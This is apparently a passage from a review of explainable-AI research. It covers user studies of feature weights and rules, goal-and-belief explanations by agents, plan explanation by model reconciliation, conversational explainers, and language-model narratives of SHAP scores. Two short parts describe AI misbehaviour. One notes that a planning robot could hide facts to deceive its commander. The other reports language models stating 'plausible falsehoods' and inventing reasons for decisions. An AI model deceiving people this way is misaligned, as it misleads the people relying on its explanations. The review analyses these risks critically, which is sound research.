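- **Number of features:** More features should make prediction harder without an explanation. Importance scores should reduce this problem, and attributions should make people more accurate as features are added.
- **Method:** SHAP and LIME should help about equally, though LIME somewhat less when it shows attributions. Scores taken directly from a network's gradients should help least.

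The second prediction is the most doubtful. It assumes that people will use the same strategies with nine bars as they did with five. Some might instead look only at the longest two or give up on the chart. The researchers present these results as hypotheses for future studies with people.

### Are weights easier to use than rules?

Before 2026, studies disagreed about whether people understand weights or rules better. In one, short rules helped people predict outputs more precisely and with less effort. Another found that LIME's weights helped more than rules did, and a third found decision trees easier to follow than logistic regression, which uses weights.

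*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a second study by the same three researchers, compared weights and rules directly. Participants saw either the weights of a linear formula, a decision tree two or three questions deep, or a random alternation between the two. Both kinds of explanation approximated how a neural network classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Someone who followed either kind perfectly would have matched the network on 90% of the test cases.

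Each of the 340 participants made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to change the network's output by altering one feature. (The paper reports 27,600 trials, although 340 × 80 is 27,200.) Participants could see the explanation on some trials and had to remember it on others.

People found rules easy to follow but hard to remember. They correctly predicted 79% of mushroom outputs and 75% of wine outputs when they could see the tree, but 64% of each when it was hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

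Neither format was better overall. Rules did better for mushrooms when people could see the explanation (79% against 66%), while weights did better for wine when they couldn't (72% against 64%). The researchers suggest this is because the wine data suited a weighted sum, while the mushroom data had more abrupt changes that a tree could represent. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

The loan model shows why the data matters. It is a weighted sum, so its weights describe it exactly. A short decision tree might decline everyone who owes more than £40,000, but the model approves someone who owes £50,000, earns £60,000 and has been in their job for 7 years.

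### How people use weights and rules

In a separate study, 24 students thought aloud as they used the explanations. Some multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results, usually rounding the numbers and skipping the small ones. For the loan applicant, the exact calculation is:

0.03 × 30 − 0.02 × 50 + 0.10 × 7 − 1.4 = −0.8

Others noticed only whether each value was high or low and whether the feature raised or lowered the score. The applicant's income is low and her debt is high, so both count against her, while her years in the job count for her. This shortcut correctly suggests a refusal here, but it can fail. Someone who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has 5 years in the job has two features in their favour and one against, yet scores −0.2.

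CoXAM, the cognitive model in this study, estimates how well each strategy worked. On the wine data, rough arithmetic was right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing, while the shortcut was right 73% of the time. On the mushroom data, arithmetic was right 63% of the time and the shortcut 53%. The researchers attribute arithmetic's better result there to smaller numbers, which are easier to multiply mentally. So showing people the exact weights can encourage a strategy they can't carry out accurately.

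Changing the output was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. According to CoXAM, people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. This took little effort but was the least successful strategy, because a change that works for one wine may not work for another.

Some attempts failed because the wine tree put the boundary in the wrong place, so people could read it correctly and still not change the network's answer. CoXAM estimates that when people could see the tree and moved a feature past one of its cut-offs, they changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. An explanation that agrees with a network on 90% of existing cases may not show people how to change the network's output.

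### Trading accuracy for time

CoXAM assumes that people choose a strategy by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = chance of being right − cost per second × time

When given both kinds of explanation, CoXAM usually relied on the tree. For the wine data with the explanation visible, it estimates that following the tree gives 72% accuracy in 8.7 seconds, while the shortcut with weights gives 76% in 11.2 seconds. The tree is the better choice for anyone willing to give up about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy for each second saved.

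This is a plausible reason for people to prefer a less accurate explanation, but the study doesn't establish it. The researchers assumed that reading an item takes one second and a calculation takes two, and didn't try to match people's actual response times.

CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy well for predictions (r = 0.91) and less well for attempts to change the output (r = 0.72). It usually matched individual answers better than simpler models did. But for people who used rules for mushrooms, a model that simply followed the tree did slightly better after accounting for the number of adjustable parts in each model.

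Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the CoXAM settings that represent people's memory and patience, but they didn't simulate new designs. Simulated participants who forgot more or cared more about speed made worse predictions. Forgetting had the least effect on the shortcut with weights, so the simulations suggest that weights would suit people who have to work without the explanation in front of them. CoXAM also succeeded more often at changing the output when it moved a feature well past the boundary in the explanation. A designer could test an explanation with instructions to do the same.

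### From wine to loan applications

Both cognitive models deal with small tables of data and two possible outputs. The researchers also fitted them to the same kind of answers that the models were meant to explain, so a good fit shows only that people could have reasoned in these ways. A stronger test would be to predict how people will answer when given a new explanation, and then recruit people to try it.

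The participants may also have been better than average at reading explanations. Before the main experiments, the researchers excluded people who failed questions about how to read the display. They excluded 165 in the CoAX study and 300 in the CoXAM study, almost half of those they had recruited. Some may have been careless, but others may have misunderstood the explanations, and a bank can't exclude applicants who misunderstand its explanations.

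Both studies also used neutral labels such as "Type 1" and "Type 2", and topics that most people know little about. This made it easier to study how people learn from an explanation, but participants could bring few of the expectations that Yang and colleagues found to be important. A loan applicant already has ideas about what a bank should consider, so she may read −0.9 for income as a judgement about repayments. A participant who sees −0.9 for sulphates has no similar ideas to help interpret the number.

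## Do explanations by goals and beliefs, or in conversation, help people?

A loan applicant who sees −0.9 beside her income may guess at the reason, for example that the bank doubts she can afford the repayments. The system could prevent this by stating its reasons in terms of goals and beliefs, or by letting her ask what the number means. Dazeley and colleagues' strong explanations do both, but researchers have mostly tested the two approaches separately. Nearly all the studies of explanations by goals and beliefs measure what people prefer, while the studies of conversation also measure what people can do afterwards.

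### Why did the phone buy a bus ticket?

Goals and beliefs are easiest to report when programmers have built the system out of them. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires (outcomes it should bring about) and intentions (plans it is carrying out). Its explanations can cite the beliefs and desires the program used, so they can be faithful in a way that a language model's account of itself may not be.

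Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine SAM, a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. SAM's explanation could include four elements:

- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
- **Valuings**, which say what is good or bad about an option: the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
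- **Desires:** SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus.
- **Links**, which say how one step makes another possible: SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.

Participants came from lectures, student mailing lists and social media, and one of the analyses covers 74 of them. They rated five explanations on how believable, acceptable and comprehensible they were, then ranked them. Winikoff and Sidorenko used the rankings to estimate the effect of each element. Valuings made the odds of preferring an explanation about 11 times as high, beliefs 2.3 times and desires 1.7 times, while links cut the odds by about two-thirds. Multiplying these effects gives the following comparison:

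| Explanation | Odds of ranking above beliefs alone |
| --- | --- |
| Beliefs and valuings | 11 to 1 |
| All four elements | 5.9 to 1 |
| Valuings alone | 4.9 to 1 |
| Beliefs and desires | 1.7 to 1 |
| Beliefs alone | – |

People's favourite explanation was neither the shortest nor the longest, which is evidence against the approach of earlier systems that gave only one belief or one desire. But five explanations are too few to separate the effects of four elements properly. The figure for valuings, for example, depends on how much people preferred beliefs with valuings to beliefs alone. The only explanation with links was also the longest, and Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge that people may have disliked its length rather than the links.

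The scenario may also have favoured valuings. The user usually walks or cycles, so people would naturally ask why SAM chose the bus instead. The missing bicycle rules out cycling, but only the valuing explains why the user shouldn't walk. People may have preferred the valuing because it answered their question, and a belief could have been the deciding factor in a different scenario.

### A household robot's reasons

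*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) tested explanations by beliefs and goals across many more situations. The researchers described 28 actions by a household robot to 468 people in the UK, with one explanation for each. For example, if the robot prepared a meal, the belief explanation was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Other explanations gave the robot's goal, combined the goal with the belief (a hybrid), or only restated the action.

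Each participant saw seven explanations of each type and rated from 1 to 7 how useful they were for understanding the action. The totals could therefore range from 7 to 49:

| Explanation | Median total |
| --- | --- |
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| Restated action | 20 |

Hybrid explanations came first or joint first for 64% of participants. They also contained more information than the others, and the study had no explanation with two beliefs or two goals for comparison. The study therefore shows that people like having both reasons, but not that they need one to be a belief and the other a goal.

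These ratings partly measure how people feel about the robot. Participants who felt more positively about it rated every type of explanation higher, including the restatements, which explain nothing. Kopecka and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each person's score for restatements from their other scores. After that, attitude no longer predicted the ratings, and hybrid explanations still scored highest.

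Beliefs also scored significantly higher than goals, but only after this correction. Subtracting the same number from both of a person's scores can't change which is higher, so this is weak evidence that people prefer beliefs.

Beliefs alone did much better here than in the bus scenario. One likely reason is that people can often work out the goal. Someone told that it is nearly mealtime can guess why the robot is cooking, but someone told that there is money for a bus still doesn't know why they shouldn't walk. A designer could therefore choose to give the reason that the listener is unlikely to guess.

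### Do people want to hear a car's goals?

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) had people write the explanations themselves. Fifty-four participants watched short traffic animations and explained what a blue car did. The four prompts were to describe the car's actions, explain why it took those actions to reach its goal (teleological), say what influenced it (mechanistic), and suggest changes to the scene that would make it act differently (counterfactual).

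People often mentioned purposes without being asked. Of the 361 answers to the purely descriptive prompt, 38% mentioned one, for example that the car waited to let pedestrians cross. Of the other answers, 73% contained at least two kinds of explanation.

Another 382 people rated 986 of the explanations. Each person saw one scene and 13 explanations of it, and the researchers averaged their ratings of satisfaction, detail and completeness into a single quality score. Explanations from the goal and mechanistic prompts both scored slightly higher than counterfactuals, by about the same amount (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, respectively).

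The wording of an explanation could matter much more than its type. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped at a crossing. One answer to the goal prompt, that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

The stronger evidence for goals is that raters scored an explanation higher the more they thought it addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt had produced it. This predicted quality better than mentions of other road users, road layout or traffic laws did, although the simple correlation was modest, at about 0.31. The study's design may have contributed to this result, because the researchers told the writers, but not the raters, where the car was going. An explanation that mentioned the destination therefore gave raters new information, while one that mentioned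 pedestrians added little because raters could already see them in the video.

The low ratings for counterfactuals seem to conflict with the drink-driving experiments, in which people found counterfactuals more satisfying than causes. But the tasks differed. The drink-driving experiments involved a simple rule, the legal alcohol limit, and researchers wrote the counterfactuals as explanations. In the driving study, the prompt asked people to "describe changes to the scenario", and raters then judged the answers as explanations of the car's actions. Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual can express a purpose if it changes the action instead of its cause, as in "If the car hadn't stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians." The prompt discouraged such answers.

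People wrote similar explanations for a "self-driving car" and a "car". Half of the writers read about each, and the wording made no significant difference to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations or how highly they rated them. The researchers also concluded that people are just as happy to hear about goals when a machine is driving. But the study doesn't show that listeners would accept these explanations equally from a machine and a human driver, because the raters' questions called it a self-driving car throughout.

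The participants were explaining an animation, so there was no driving system for their explanations to be faithful to. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations by goals help people predict what a vehicle will do. They also warn that a company could use such explanations to draw attention away from its designers after an accident. For example, "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" makes the car sound like a driver, even if the accident happened because an engineer decided to disable the brakes.

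### Turning a log into reasons

An explanation by goals and beliefs is more credible if it comes from a record of what the program did. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, propose building one from a log at three levels. Suppose a delivery robot arrives late because it stopped to recharge. Its story might look like this (the example is invented):

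| Level | Intended reader | What the story might contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implementation | Developers | The program added the belief "battery low", created the goal "charge", selected a plan and started the action "go to dock" |
| Design | Designers | The robot believed its battery was low, adopted the goal of charging and formed an intention to go to the dock |
| Domain | Users and experts in the task | The parcel was late because the robot had to recharge on the way |

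Two kinds of function produce these accounts. Mapping functions combine low-level events into higher-level ones, so several log entries can become a single intention. Explanation functions connect events on the same level. At the implementation level, they explain an event by the nearest goal that belongs to the same intention, and at the design level, by the closest event that caused it. For example, going to the dock can be traced to an intention, and that intention to a goal.

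The domain level is the one that would help most people, but it needs information that isn't in the log. For example, the program's record of its battery doesn't show that a customer was expecting a parcel at noon. Yan and colleagues suggest taking such knowledge from use cases, written descriptions of what users need a system to do. Their prototype covers only the implementation and design levels, and they demonstrate it on an example without testing it on users.

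They also think the framework could extend to language-model agents. The mapping would be harder to check for those agents, because a BDI program logs each goal it adopts, whereas a language model's log may contain only text from which someone has to infer the goal.

### Explaining only what the person doesn't know

A robot may have hundreds of beliefs, most of which the listener shares. Model reconciliation is a way to choose which ones to mention. It applies to planners, which are programs that find the most efficient sequence of actions to reach a goal. The planner compares its model of the task with the person's and explains only the differences that make its plan look wrong to them.

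Suppose a rescue robot has three routes to a room, and its commander is using a map from before the building was damaged:

| Route | Cost on the commander's map | Actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 16, because the robot would have to clear rubble |
| B | Blocked | 8 |
| C | 12 | 12 |

A wall has also collapsed in another wing, where it affects none of the routes. The robot chooses B. The commander thinks that B is impossible and that A would be quickest.

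Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compare three explanations that a planner could give:

- **Every difference:** there is rubble on A, B is clear and a wall has collapsed in the other wing.
- **Differences that affect actions in the plan:** B is clear. The commander now knows that the plan will work, but still thinks A would be better.
- **The smallest complete explanation:** there is rubble on A and B is clear.

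An explanation is complete if it makes the robot's plan the best one on the updated map:

cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan

The rubble raises the cost of A to 16 and the open corridor lowers the cost of B to 8, so B becomes the route with the lowest cost. The collapsed wall doesn't affect the comparison, so the robot can leave it out of its explanation.

The robot could also choose a plan that needs less explaining. If it mentions only the rubble, the commander will think C is best, so the robot could take C at a cost of 12. If it says nothing, it could take A, as the commander expects, at a cost of 16. Chakraborti and colleagues' experiment shows the same trade-off between plan cost and explanation. The robot's lowest-cost plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 updates to the person's map. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed 1 update, and plans that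 already looked best to the person had a cost of 16.

The method requires the robot to have an accurate model of what the commander believes. In the experiments it had one, because the researchers supplied both maps. In practice, the robot has to estimate her beliefs, and if that estimate wrongly includes knowledge of the rubble, its explanation will leave out the fact she needs.

### Two studies with rescue maps

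Chakraborti and colleagues first tested whether people would explain plans this way themselves. Twenty-two participants acted as the robot and marked corrections on a colleague's map to justify 12 plans. Twelve of the participants only had to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference. The other 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest complete explanation.

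The second group's choices show that people can find the differences that matter, but not that they naturally prefer brief explanations, because the group was told to be brief. Participants were more confident that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of other routes.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander in a game. They saw the robot's route, could ask for an explanation, and had to decide whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. A correct answer therefore scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation was worth asking for if it raised someone's chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points.

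People who asked for explanations usually answered correctly, but the study had no group that played without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. After a complete explanation, the correct answer was always that the plan was the best one, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have done just as well. Cases where the explanation showed only that the route was possible are more informative. Participants generally recognised that this didn't prove the route was the best, which suggests they were reasoning about the maps.

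Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. When the plan already looked best on their own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. They may have been unsure of their own calculations, because finding the best route is difficult for a person.

Only the maps differed in these studies. The method can also handle differences in goals or abilities, but the experiments don't show whether people can follow an explanation such as "I am also trying to save my battery."

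Knowing what someone believes also makes it easier to mislead them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the same techniques can support lies and deception. A robot that preferred route C could report the rubble on A but hide the fact that B was open, and the commander would agree that C was best. Her agreement would show only that the plan fitted her map, which could still be inaccurate.

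### Talking to an expert

Model reconciliation works out what a person needs to know before they ask. In a conversation, they can ask for themselves.

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested the benefit of follow-up questions with 120 people who had never done research on explainable AI. Participants saw explanations of image classifiers from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to draw a heat map over the image. Half then chatted about an explanation with a human expert they thought was an AI system, a setup called a "Wizard of Oz" experiment. The others spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the explanation by themselves.

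The test asked people to choose the most accurate of three networks. For each of five images, all three networks gave the same answer, so only their explanations could help. Guessing would score about 33%:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

With either method, the conversation group improved by about 12 percentage points more than the reading group, or roughly 0.6 of a question out of five. The choice of method made a much larger difference. Before any conversation, people with Grad-CAM already scored more than 40 points above those with LIME, so replacing LIME would have helped more than adding a conversation with an expert.

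Conversation also changed how people felt. Their ratings of their own understanding rose by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust in the explanation method rose by about 0.8. In the reading group, both changed little. Reading also slightly lowered people's ratings of how useful the explanations were. (Some of the statistics are unreliable as printed. For people's willingness to use explanations in future, the paper gives the same F value, 3.92, with p-values of .005 and below .001, but that value corresponds to about .05.)

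People's ratings of their own understanding did not always match their performance. Before the conversations, people given Grad-CAM explanations got about four out of five questions right but rated their understanding near the middle of the scale. They could choose the better heat map without knowing how the method had produced it.

The test has a related weakness. The researchers reasonably wanted to test people on explanations that contained useful information, so they chose images for which the better network had the more sensible explanation, such as a heat map that covered a cat's head and body but not the background. But someone could then do well by choosing the heat map closest to what they would have highlighted themselves. That strategy would fail with an accurate network that relied on unexpected parts of an image. The test also doesn't show whether people could predict a network's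 output.

### Replacing the expert with a model

Few organisations can provide a human expert for every user. *Conversational Explanations* tests an automated replacement called EMCEE, built from LLaVa-1.5, a model that processes both images and text. There were too few real conversations to train it on, so the researchers had the model write its own. They repeated three steps five times:

1. The model generated 2,000 conversations about four explanation methods, with a penalty for words it had already used, to encourage variety.
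2. A separate program removed answers that it judged to be false.
3. The researchers trained the model on the conversations that remained.

The filter had learned from 1,500 true and false sentences about machine learning. It misclassified about one in five sentences in its final test, so some false answers probably stayed in the training data.

The researchers then divided 60 people equally among EMCEE, the original LLaVa-1.5 and reading alone. They report that EMCEE's users improved the most in understanding, acceptance, trust and choosing the better network, but with only 20 people in each group, the size of these advantages is uncertain. EMCEE's and LLaVa-1.5's users could all ask whatever they liked, so this experiment can show what the earlier one couldn't, that EMCEE's advantage over LLaVa-1.5 must have come from its answers and not from the chance to ask questions.

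EMCEE's answers overlapped more with the human experts' wording than the original model's did, with scores about 80% higher. An answer can share many words with an expert's and still be wrong, so ratings by people are more useful. Three people rated a sample of each model's answers, covering 10 questions of each of three types. They judged EMCEE's answers to be more accurate for every type and easier to understand overall.

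### Is it the conversation or the information?

These experiments support answering people's questions, but they don't show that the answers have to come in a conversation. The reading groups had no one to tell them what they were missing, while the conversation groups had an expert who could explain what the colours meant or how LIME works. They therefore received more information as well as a different format.

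A fairer comparison would give the reading group written answers to common questions. The questions could come from the 397 that Zhang and colleagues collected from the experts' 60 conversations. Many of these were about basic machine learning, what explanation methods are and how they work. If people learned as much from a page of answers as from a conversation, a designer could write the page once and check it carefully, instead of relying on a model to answer correctly every time.

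Studies could therefore get different results without contradicting each other. Conversation should look most helpful when a knowledgeable person answers and the alternative is to look again at a confusing picture. It should look less helpful when a model gives poor answers or when the alternative is a good set of written answers. Results also depend on what a study measures, because people may enjoy asking questions and trust the explanation more, even if they do no better on a test.

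Neither experiment included deliberately false answers, so the results don't show whether people would notice a mistake, or whether the extra trust would make them more likely to believe it.

### Which levels have people tried?

The conversation experiments used only reactive explanations, which describe how a system responded to its input. They show that people can benefit more from a heat map by discussing it, but the image classifiers had no changing goals or beliefs about other people to discuss.

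Disposition explanations cite a system's own goals and beliefs. The evidence about them from SAM, the household robot and the blue car consists of ratings and rankings. The rescue game comes closest to testing performance, because people had to judge a plan after learning what the robot knew, but it had no comparison group without explanations.

The social and cultural levels have much less support. SAM's statement that speed mattered most to the user resembles a social explanation because it expresses a belief about another person. But it always appeared with the fact that the bus was quicker than walking, so people may have liked the explanation because of that fact. In the driving study, people gave higher ratings to explanations that mentioned "the road layout or traffic laws". That question combined traffic laws, which belong to the cultural level because they create expectations about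 how a car should behave, with road layout, which doesn't belong there.

People may ask for meta-explanations more often than Dazeley and colleagues expected when they kept these out of the normal conversation. Those who talked to the expert often asked how the explanation method worked, but this may be because their task was to understand it, and a passenger in a self-driving car might never ask.

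None of these studies tests the order that Dazeley and colleagues recommend, which starts with social or cultural reasons and moves to lower-level ones as the person asks for more. The rescue game could be adapted to test it. One group of commanders would first hear the rule the robot was following, and another would first hear what the robot had detected. Both groups could then ask questions before judging whether the robot's plan was sound.

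## Can a language model write the explanation people want?

People used to select what a reader needed from a raw explanation and put it into words. Developers now often give this job to a language model, which can write a different text for every loan applicant. A method such as SHAP still computes the raw explanation, so anyone can compare the text with the numbers behind it. When a language model explains its own answer, there may be no such numbers.

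### From scores to a narrative

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a typical pipeline to explain predictions about credit, employment and education. A conventional model made each prediction and SHAP scored the features. The researchers then gave a language model a prompt with five parts:

1. background on the data and the prediction
2. what SHAP scores mean
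3. the person's details, next to the averages for people the model accepted, with the predicted probability and the cut-off
4. the three features with the largest scores, positive or negative
5. what the narrative should cover and how it should read

Ordinary software chose the three features before the language model wrote anything. The rule it used is easy to check but doesn't depend on what the loan applicant asks. If she asked why her friend got a loan, the software would still put income first, although debt accounts for most of the difference between her and her friend.

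The language model needs the applicant's details because −0.9 alone isn't enough to write a readable sentence. But it can also use those details to produce reasons that aren't in the scores. An early system in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) did something similar with an image. A classifier had labelled a lighthouse a missile, and a counterfactual method had identified a cloud as the part of the picture that mattered. The language model suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The counterfactual is evidence that the cloud affected the label, but the language model added the explanation about the trail.

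### Eight sets of instructions for the same student

*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) lets the language model choose the causes and tries several theories of how it should choose. The system writes feedback for students on online courses. A neural network predicts whether a student will pass, using 45 features from the first five weeks, such as how regularly they study. One of three methods then explains the prediction: LIME, CEM (which finds what must be present or absent for the prediction to hold) or MC-LIME (which finds the fewest changes to LIME's features that would reverse it).

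The language model receives the results, the student's data and a description of the course. It also receives a few lines of instructions based on a theory of explanation:

| Theory | What the language model should look for |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | Causes that matter to this student and that the student doesn't already know |
| Abnormal conditions | A cause that is unusual, recent and within the student's control |
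| Contrast | The difference between what happened and what could have happened |
| Necessity and robustness | Causes that the result depended on and that apply widely |
| Pearl's model | The smallest set of events that had to occur |
| Statistical relevance | How much each factor contributes to the probability |

The other two sets of instructions are a second version of the contrast instructions, in which the model first rephrases the question, and a baseline with only a request for step-by-step reasoning. With a final prompt, the model then turns the result into short feedback that follows Grice's conversational rules and three questions from research on teaching: where am I going, how am I doing, and where to next?

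Swamy and colleagues used three language models to produce 21,915 explanations for 315 students. Human experts and GPT-4o, which had also written some of the explanations, judged them by answering yes-or-no questions. On average, at least 82% of the answers were yes for every combination of theory and method.

Given simple contrastive instructions and LIME's results, the model relied solely on those results in only 45% of its texts. That rose to 98.5% when it rephrased the question first. A contrastive explanation needs an alternative to compare against, and LIME's weights don't provide one, so the model may have taken one from elsewhere. Rephrasing may have helped by making the question clearer.

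The relevance instructions have a different weakness. They require the language model to leave out what the student already knows, but the prompt template doesn't include that information. The resulting explanations still scored between 92% and 95% on the questions specific to that theory. The scores therefore show that a text appears to follow the theory, which is easier to achieve than adapting the text to a real student.

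### Preference, usefulness and behaviour

In a separate study, 114 university students read explanations that were supposedly about their own courses. They chose their favourite from sets of four, each with three iLLuMinaTE explanations and one standard explanation. They picked an iLLuMinaTE explanation 89.5% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance. On average, they chose each iLLuMinaTE explanation almost three times as often as the standard one.

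Students also rated the contrastive explanations more useful than the standard ones, at an average of 4.18 out of 5 compared with 3.59, but ratings did not differ significantly between the theories. The study therefore suggests that people like this kind of feedback, but it doesn't show which theory to use. The new graphs that GPT-4o designed to accompany the iLLuMinaTE texts may also have helped.

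Swamy and colleagues report that the explanations could improve performance by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the method used to produce them. These figures are predictions for simulated students. Participants chose an action for the following week, such as studying more regularly, and the researchers raised the matching features in the simulated students' data. A neural network then predicted better results. The network had learned that students who study regularly tend to pass, which doesn't show that real students would follow the advice or that it would help them.

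### Errors that sound reasonable

Van den Bulck and colleagues compared the narratives with the SHAP scores directly. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions each, and another model extracted what each text said about the three main features. These are the shares it got right:

| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Order of importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
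| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

With three features in each narrative, GPT-4o mini made nearly one error of direction per person. Models differ enough that these error rates will probably soon be out of date.

In 86% of the cases where the language model got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". For example, having no checking account sounds like a disadvantage, and GPT-4o mini always described it as one, but the credit model counted it in the applicant's favour.

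Language models also invented reasons when the main features didn't support the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three main features favoured passing. Two models then presented good records as risks, writing that students with no failed classes had "faced challenges in the past". A better explanation would have said that remedial classes were assigned to anyone with a predicted risk of failure above 10%, so even a student who was likely to pass could be assigned them. The researchers had chosen this cut-off to get enough cases to study.

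These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model wouldn't solve this, because the error was in how it described their experience.

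*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a serious error in a smaller model's explanation of a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predicted chance of default was 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. The explanation left out the size of the loan and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered it.

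The prompt had stated the direction of each main factor in words, so clearer instructions might not have helped. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case can't show how often this happens, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters. But the text was fluent enough to pass a casual reading.

### Checking the text against the numbers

Software can catch many of these errors and have the language model correct them. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested a system that works as follows:

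1. A language model writes a narrative about the four features with the largest SHAP scores.
2. A language model reads the narrative and extracts each feature's value, direction and rank.
3. Ordinary software compares these with the SHAP table.
4. The first model rewrites the narrative using a list of the errors.

They started with 100 narratives, deliberately taking the worst of four batches. The language model had given the right direction for 95.8% of features, but 31 narratives still contained at least one error of some kind. The best version of the system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3 after two rewrites. (The starting number differs because the extracting model didn't read every text the same way each time.)

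The checker sometimes reported errors in accurate narratives, especially when words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the order of importance unclear. He and Martens examined the narratives that still failed, but not all those that passed, so any errors the checker missed would make the system look better than it was. They considered missed errors unlikely because earlier tests of a similar checker had found none.

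They also tried adding a model that suggested ways to make the text flow better. This reduced the accuracy of the order from 90.5% to 86%, and 28 narratives still contained errors at the end. Some of its suggestions grouped similar features together or changed a feature's effect to match common sense.

### A narrative that passes every check

A text can match all the numbers and still mislead. Suppose a language model receives the loan applicant's three contributions (−0.9 for income, −0.6 for debt and +0.4 for years in her job) and writes this:

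> We declined your application mainly because your income of £30,000 is half the average, which leaves little room for repayments. You also owe £50,000, a sign that you have been borrowing to get by. Your seven years in one job show that you are dependable, but this was not enough to change our decision.

Every value, direction and rank is correct, but the loan model contains nothing about room for repayments, borrowing to get by or being dependable. The applicant may have borrowed to pay for a degree, and she could reasonably be offended by a judgement that nobody at the bank made.

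Here is how a check against the table of contributions would deal with various mistakes:

| Mistake | Would the check catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| "Your years in the job counted against you" | Yes, the direction is wrong |
| "Debt was the main reason" | Yes, income has the larger score |
| "You owe £40,000" | Yes, the value is wrong |
| The text leaves out income | Yes, if the check looks for omissions |
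| "You have been borrowing to get by" | No, the table has nothing to compare it with |
| "Earning £10,000 more would have been enough" | No, but running the loan model again would give −0.5, still a refusal |
| The contributions themselves are wrong | No, the text would match them |

The last problem matters when the raw explanation is an approximation. Pratama and Tseng combined SHAP and LIME scores, but only one feature ranked in the top three overall under both methods. A narrative could match one method's ranking and contradict the other's.

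*How good is my story?* (2024) developed the method of extracting and comparing. It calls statements such as the one about borrowing "assumptions" and tried to assess them by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. He and Martens repeated this and found perplexity almost uninformative. Even a better measure of plausibility would have a basic flaw here, because people are likely to believe plausible falsehoods.

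It would be safer to tell the language model not to add reasons, then have a person or another model check for any it added anyway. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template when a text fails the checks. The bank's template might read, "Your income lowered your score the most, followed by your debt." This would read less like a story, but the applicant would be less likely to mistake the language model's guesses for the bank's reasons.

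### What readers gain

There is some evidence that narratives help people understand a model as well as pleasing them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises later user results for the system behind the lighthouse example. General users found narratives more convincing than SHAP alone in 93% of cases. Their measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but the narratives didn't affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

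A larger and more recent study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), measured understanding only by people's own ratings. It showed 128 people seven charts and heat maps, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The texts raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01.

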